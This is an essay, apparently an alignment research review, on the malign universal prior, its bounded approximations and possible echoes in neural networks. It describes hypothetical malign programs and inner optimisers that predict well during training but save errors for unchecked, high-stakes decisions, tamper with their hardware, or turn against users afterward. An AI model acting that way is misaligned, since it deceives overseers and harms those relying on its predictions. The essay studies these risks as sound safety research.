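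Matolcsi doesn't think the AI has made an elementary mistake, since he believes most beings in its position are in simulations. He sees two faults in how people use it, and one is that its probabilities differ from theirs. A farmer in the surrendered territory can reasonably doubt that anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence an AI. The AI answers that the farmer would be right if he existed. Kosoy's agreement theorem, if true, might correct this fault.

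The second fault would remain, because simulating everyone on Earth also takes fairly little computation. People asked the AI for probabilities when they should have asked for expected values, which also weight each possibility by how much is at stake. If there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, but the real one matters a billion times as much, the real case has a probability of about one in a million but contributes a thousand times as much to the expected value as all the simulated ones combined. Christiano similarly suggested to Kosoy that malign hypotheses might dominate an agent's predictions of its own experiences without dominating its estimate of what is morally valuable.

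The universal prior comes in only if the universe is infinite, because counting copies then no longer gives a definite answer. Weighting copies by description length is one way to get a definite answer again, and a single simulation in an easily described place can then count as much as millions of others. Matolcsi says the AI doesn't need to carry out Solomonoff induction, only to make reasonable guesses about what else exists. He adds that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

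Several replies criticised the AI more than the argument. One called it defective because it predicted well in simulations and terribly in reality. Another proposed designing it to care only about accuracy for its makers in the real universe. A third said an AI that reasoned this way would obey any stranger who threatened it with enough simulated torture. It added that companies would train this out of their chatbots long before they reached superhuman AI. Matolcsi agreed that training would not produce an AI like the one in his story.

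The reply closest to Steiner's view was that simulators could want anything, so the AI can't infer how to act from being in a simulation. Matolcsi answered that nearly all simulators would at least want humanity to hand power to an AI that estimates the values of possible simulators and serves them. He also expected a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power to learn something about how those values are distributed. His critic thought learning this would be close to impossible and called it the crux of their disagreement.

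Even a very weak estimate of what simulators would reward may be enough to sway the AI, though. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that simulators will decide what it sees, and thinks they are only two percentage points more likely to reward surrender than war. This favours surrender by about two points. Even if war is 80 points better in the real world, the 0.1% probability of being there reduces that advantage to 0.08 points. Steiner would be right about such an AI only if its information about the simulators were almost exactly zero. More plausibly, the AI would never become so confident that it was in a simulation, and neither Kosoy's story nor Matolcsi's shows that it would.

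### Refusing to give in

Simulating someone to influence them is pointless if the simulators know that person will ignore them. Kosoy says in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that people who studied metacosmology would need to commit in advance not to give in to blackmail from simulators. A commenter on Wyeth's post applied this reasoning to the prior itself, arguing that the probability that simulators are producing an agent's observations depends on whether they expect to gain by it, so it should fall to zero for an agent that would never respond.

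Someone objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any policy, and that those beliefs come from the prior. If the prior were manipulated, the agent's model of the world would begin to predict that most of its options lead to disaster, and the agent wouldn't see this as a threat from an identifiable being. It can't choose to disregard its own predictions, and any suspicion that someone has tampered with them would also come from the prior.

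I find this objection convincing for an AI whose beliefs come from a process it can't inspect. A policy of refusal is more likely to work for an AI that represents the simulators explicitly, as the Holy One does, because it can recognise what it is refusing. The policy does little for Matolcsi's AI, which makes no decisions and only reports what it expects to see. Its users could refuse, but they receive only a probability.

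Kosoy also mentions the possibility of an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start. People would have to use metacosmology themselves to design one, and she warns that this might be very difficult in practice.

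## Whether approximations and neural networks inherit the problem

Steiner's second reason for not worrying is that the malign prior has no "echoes" in the methods people can run. His examples are AIXI-tl and gradient descent. AIXI-tl is an agent that considers only programs up to a fixed length l and running time t. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. He argues that anything these methods can't simulate doesn't affect them.

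### Limits on length and running time

A commenter on Xu's post estimated the limit of a direct search through programs. If every atom in the universe checked one program per Planck time until the universe ran down, about 10^110 years from now, the search would cover about 2^800 programs, so it would not get past programs about 800 bits long.

However, the search excludes the simulators because they take too long to run, not because their programs are too long. Xu's central estimate for a program that produces them was 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which is well within the search's reach. But the search can spend only one Planck time on each program, and a civilisation takes vastly longer to evolve. The same limit excludes our own universe, since its laws may fit in a few hundred bits but nobody inside it can run them from the beginning. Xu replied to a similar objection that limits on time and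 memory penalise every hypothesis, and that he saw no reason for them to penalise universes with agents more than others. That is true of Steiner's two teams, since a strict time limit removes both. The remaining programs take shortcuts, and they don't have to contain a universe at all.

A gentler limit is the speed prior, devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes it as much like the Solomonoff prior, but accounting for running time. In the version Xu discusses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the logarithm of a program's running time is added to its length, so doubling the time adds one bit. Xu thought this might help, because the simulators need so long before they can predict anything.

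The penalty is small, though. A run of 10^100 steps adds a penalty of about 332 bits, roughly what Steiner allows for the laws of a universe, while some of the leads in his comparison are millions of bits. A program that worked through every quantum branch would incur a far larger one, but both teams may need such a program.

Xu also relays an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that even very fast programs could be malign. A fast way to classify pictures might be to search for a neural network and then use it. Finding a fast network could take longer than finding a slow one, so the fastest program overall might use a slower network. That network's extra running time could go towards some other goal.

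AIXI-tl is a poor example for Steiner. It is a bounded version of AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. One commenter under Wyeth's post took AIXI-tl to be a predictor that runs every program within its limits, but another pointed out that it searches for proofs. Marcus Hutter, who designed both agents, explains in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and that the agent accepts only estimates it can prove. The proofs concern expected reward under the universal prior, to which short, slow programs contribute most. Hutter notes that a proof can account for such programs without running them.

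So AIXI-tl could, in principle, respond to simulators it cannot run. But it would need a formal proof, within a fixed length, about what a whole civilisation would do, which seems very unlikely. In any case, nobody can run AIXI-tl at a useful size. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives its computing time as about t × 2^l, and for programs of 800 bits, the factor 2^l alone would use up all the computation available in the universe.

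### Cut-off induction and its error bound

The simpler method the commenter had in mind is cut-off induction, a computable version of Solomonoff's method. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, works it out in *From SLT to AIT* (2025). Cut-off induction treats every string of N bits as a program, gives all the strings equal weight, and halts any program that exceeds a set amount of time or memory. Shorter programs still get more weight, because bits after the end of a program have no effect. A program of K bits begins 2^(N−K) of the 2^N strings, so its share of the total weight is 2^(−K).

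To measure errors, Bushnaq uses log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log₂ p bits. It loses nothing if it was certain and right, one bit if it gave the truth a probability of one half, and 20 bits if it gave the truth about one chance in a million. Write L for a predictor's total loss and K(P) for the description length of an allowed program P. Then, for every such program,

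L(cut-off induction) ≤ L(P) + K(P).

Cut-off induction averages over all allowed programs, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of data is at least P's probability times P's share, 2^(−K(P)). Taking logarithms gives the inequality. Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the general version and notes that it holds for every sequence, however it is produced. If some allowed program of 1,000 bits predicts well, cut-off induction will never fall more than 1,000 bits behind it, even after a trillion predictions.

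Bushnaq took this as evidence that the method behaves sensibly. A critic replied that the bound limits the total error but not its timing, so a program with goals could predict accurately for years and save its errors for the decisions that matter to those goals. Giving the truth a probability of 2^(−20) adds 20 bits of error, so a bound of 1,000 bits allows the program to be nearly certain and wrong 50 times. The critic offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the bound would rule out such programs.

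A malign program can make fewer than 50 errors before it loses control, because the limit depends on how many bits shorter it is than the honest program. Suppose the honest program takes 1,000 bits and the malign one 700. The malign program starts out 2^300 times as probable, and each 20-bit error cuts that ratio by a factor of 2^20. After 15 errors the two are equally probable, and the malign program soon loses control. If the malign program takes 990 bits, a single 20-bit error makes it less probable than the honest one. But a 20-bit lead is enough for one disastrous recommendation.

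It is harder to say whether any malign program would have such a lead. The critic pointed out that a time limit excludes the true physics of our universe, so the search might find a short program that is a good general learner. Bushnaq answered that a learner that ends up running some other program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The critic thought a moderately complex world could easily take more bits to describe than a learner.

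Both can be right, because a learner starts with less knowledge and makes early mistakes as a result. A 500-bit learner that loses 400 bits while it learns is still 100 bits ahead of a 1,000-bit program with all the knowledge built in. But this shows only that a learner can beat a program with built-in knowledge. An honest learner of the same length would do equally well, so the malign one needs some further advantage. For example, "predict well for now" might follow from a goal that is simpler to write down than honest prediction.

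Bushnaq also conceded that the bound assumes programs can do nothing except output predictions. On a real computer, a program might tamper with the machine that runs it.

### Whether more data solves the problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had raised Solomonoff's guarantee of accuracy in his review of Xu's post. He concluded that enough training data before the first question would remove the malign agents' influence, although nobody can calculate how much is enough. The problem would then remain only in environments that contain the predictor or react to it, which his review had treated as an exception. He thought it would disappear there too, once there was a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

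The bound for cut-off induction holds even in these environments, but it is less reassuring there. If an opponent always does what the predictor considers less likely, the predictor loses at least one bit every time, and the bound implies only that the allowed programs do badly too. Sterkenburg uses this construction, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. A self-fulfilling forecast is worse in a way, because if a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank, the program behind the forecast gets a perfect score.

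Christiano made the reply about decisions without feedback. The malign agents would have to recognise such decisions, but if they can, no amount of ordinary data helps, because an answer that nobody checks adds nothing to a program's measured loss. The same is true of forecasts about options that people reject. If a program predicts that a treaty would end in disaster and the government therefore doesn't sign it, nobody finds out whether the program was right.

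Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but thought that catastrophes were not central to it. He said the problem depends on whether people can tell which decision is correct, because if they can, they can put such decisions into the training data beforehand. Someone replied that people must also find the inputs on which the system would misbehave. If they can't find them in advance and one error is catastrophic, they learn about the problem too late, even if they could have recognised the right decision.

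This disagreement applies to any trained predictor, even one unrelated to the universal prior. Steiner's appeal to limited computing power therefore addresses only part of the worry, because waiting for an unchecked decision takes very little computation.

### Whether neural networks share the universal prior's fault

Christiano thinks neural networks have a version of the same problem. Like the universal prior, a deep network can represent a very wide range of hypotheses, and training starts from a poor prior over them. Training can select a good hypothesis directly, as a simple predictor, or indirectly, through a program that works out a better prior and then uses it, much as Xu's python^10 programs ran through exec. An agent that reasons "I think, therefore I am" can already dismiss the vast majority of programs, because they describe worlds where it wouldn't exist.

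Christiano expects that the simplest good priors a system could learn will be goal-directed. Some might predict well only because doing so serves an unrelated goal, and stop predicting well when nobody can check them. He considers this a large obstacle in theory but is unsure how serious it is in practice. He would prefer to solve it by giving the system such a good prior from the start that no agent inside it could do better.

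This argument doesn't require a network to simulate a universe. A network with a trillion parameters performs roughly two trillion operations to produce one word or part of a word. A million such steps come to about 10^18 operations, far too few to simulate even the Earth, which has about 10^51 electrons. Steiner is therefore right that no network of this kind contains his Team Manipulation. But Christiano's inner agents are much smaller, and they only have to be better at learning than the system that found them.

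Cleo Nardo (2022) tries to restore a role for the simulators themselves. In her example, Alice finds a box with a button and asks a future language model whether the box makes ice cream. The box actually releases gremlins, Nardo's name for the malign agents. If the model has learned to estimate how many possible worlds contain an ice-cream box, Alice is fairly safe. But it might have learned to estimate what a machine would report after simulating all those worlds. Gremlins in some of the simulated worlds would send their own Alice a real ice-cream maker to raise the machine's count, and a model able to work this out would raise its answer too. If it predicted that gremlins could break into the machine's software, it might answer 99%. As in Kosoy's story, the model only reasons about the gremlins and never simulates any.

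Nardo considers the two rules equally valid generalisations from the training data. They agree on nearly all ordinary text, so training may never distinguish them. But the second rule adds an imaginary machine that doesn't improve predictions, and a system with any preference for simplicity would tend to leave the machine out. Nardo also lists reasons for doubt, including that gremlins in a long program could shift even a true Solomonoff predictor only very slightly.

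### How closely networks approximate Solomonoff's method

If neural networks came closer to the universal prior as they improved, its faults might become more relevant. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reviews some of the results that suggest a resemblance. Delétang and colleagues argued that modelling language is equivalent to compressing it. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the output of random programs. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, predicted it best, though they did worse on sequences of unfamiliar lengths. Wan and Mei found that transformers improve more from further training on examples they had predicted badly, as expected if training resembled Bayesian updating.

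Sterkenburg discusses a study of untrained networks by Mingard and colleagues (2025). They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed on strings of true-or-false inputs. Simple functions turned up far more often. The probability of a function fell roughly as two to the minus its complexity, which is the form of the universal prior. They measured complexity with a standard file-compression method because the true description length can't be computed.

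In the most direct theoretical result, Bushnaq proves a version of the error bound for Bayesian learning on a neural network. This version replaces program length with the fraction of parameter settings that behave like a good predictor. If one setting in 2^500 does so, the extra loss is at most 500 bits plus a small allowance for inexact matches. The bound holds even when new data differ from the training data.

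In an earlier sketch, *Proof idea* (2025), Bushnaq had hoped to show that such learning is a bounded form of Solomonoff induction, with gradient descent as an approximation that takes little compute. One respondent objected at length that program length enters Solomonoff's theory only because it is built into the prior. With continuous parameters, the dominant error comes from a different quantity, whose contribution keeps growing with the logarithm of the amount of data. By the time of *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq thought that programs could probably emulate any network, but that the reverse was likely false for arbitrary network designs. He had not managed to prove the reverse even for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

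Another commenter doubted the link to gradient descent. Bayesian learning compares all parameter settings at once, whereas gradient descent moves from one setting to a nearby one, so the two may reach very different solutions. The universal prior's malignity depends on short programs getting the most weight wherever they are in the space of programs. Under gradient descent, a malign program that can't be reached in small steps has no influence, however short it is.

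Other recent papers are also cautious about equating neural networks with Solomonoff induction. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) connects transformer parameters to Turing machines and proves that certain description-length objectives compress optimally in the limit, but it presents these as new objectives, not as a description of ordinary training. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), networks trained on the output of random programs get their structure from that data, and more computing power doesn't turn ordinary training into an average over programs. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction, and adds that Solomonoff's guarantee of accuracy does not automatically carry over.

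Sterkenburg objects that, for any computable prediction method, someone can choose a universal Turing machine and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Calling a method an approximation therefore tells us almost nothing about how it behaves. Every such approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its reliability on all computable patterns. He finds Mingard's result interesting as a fact about one kind of network and one kind of simplicity, but sees little use in treating it as a stand-in for the universal prior.

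His objection applies to arguments on both sides of the dispute over malignity. The claim that neural networks approximate the universal prior is too weak to show that they inherit its simulators. The limits that exclude the simulators also don't show that a network's own biases are harmless.

### Simulators and inner optimisers

Christiano's small agents are examples of what alignment researchers call inner optimisers, goal-directed processes that arise inside a trained system and may pursue something other than the training objective. Steiner accepts that large networks might contain them and that they look a little like his simulators, but he thinks the resemblance is misleading. Simulators exist because a program ran a universe long enough for intelligent life to evolve, and their power comes from having enormous amounts of computation. Inner optimisers would arise because pursuing goals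 is a good way to solve problems, and they wouldn't need computation on that scale. He concludes that we can learn little about one by studying the other.

A commenter on Xu's post disagreed and called the simulators a special case of dangerous inner optimisers. Xu agreed with the commenter. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021) explains that in both cases, a learning method's biases favour agents that seek power. These agents predict the training data correctly to survive, then turn against their users when conditions change after training.

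The two views are compatible, since Steiner is describing where the agents come from and his critics are describing what they do next. Some lessons apply to both kinds of agent because they behave alike. The error bound excludes neither, and unchecked decisions give both an opportunity. But because their origins differ, a remedy for one may not work on the other. A strict limit on running time gets rid of simulators, but an inner optimiser may be fast enough to stay within it. A preference for short programs may even favour inner optimisers, because a compact search for good answers can replace a long list of memorised ones. Removing bridge rules, as Kosoy proposes, takes away the simulators' advantage in describing an observer's data, but an inner optimiser that succeeds by solving problems well doesn't need that advantage.

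The commenter who called simulators a special case did not expect to encounter any. He thought inner optimisation would be a real problem, but that it would look more like a process that treats its builders as part of the environment to optimise than like aliens in the Game of Life.
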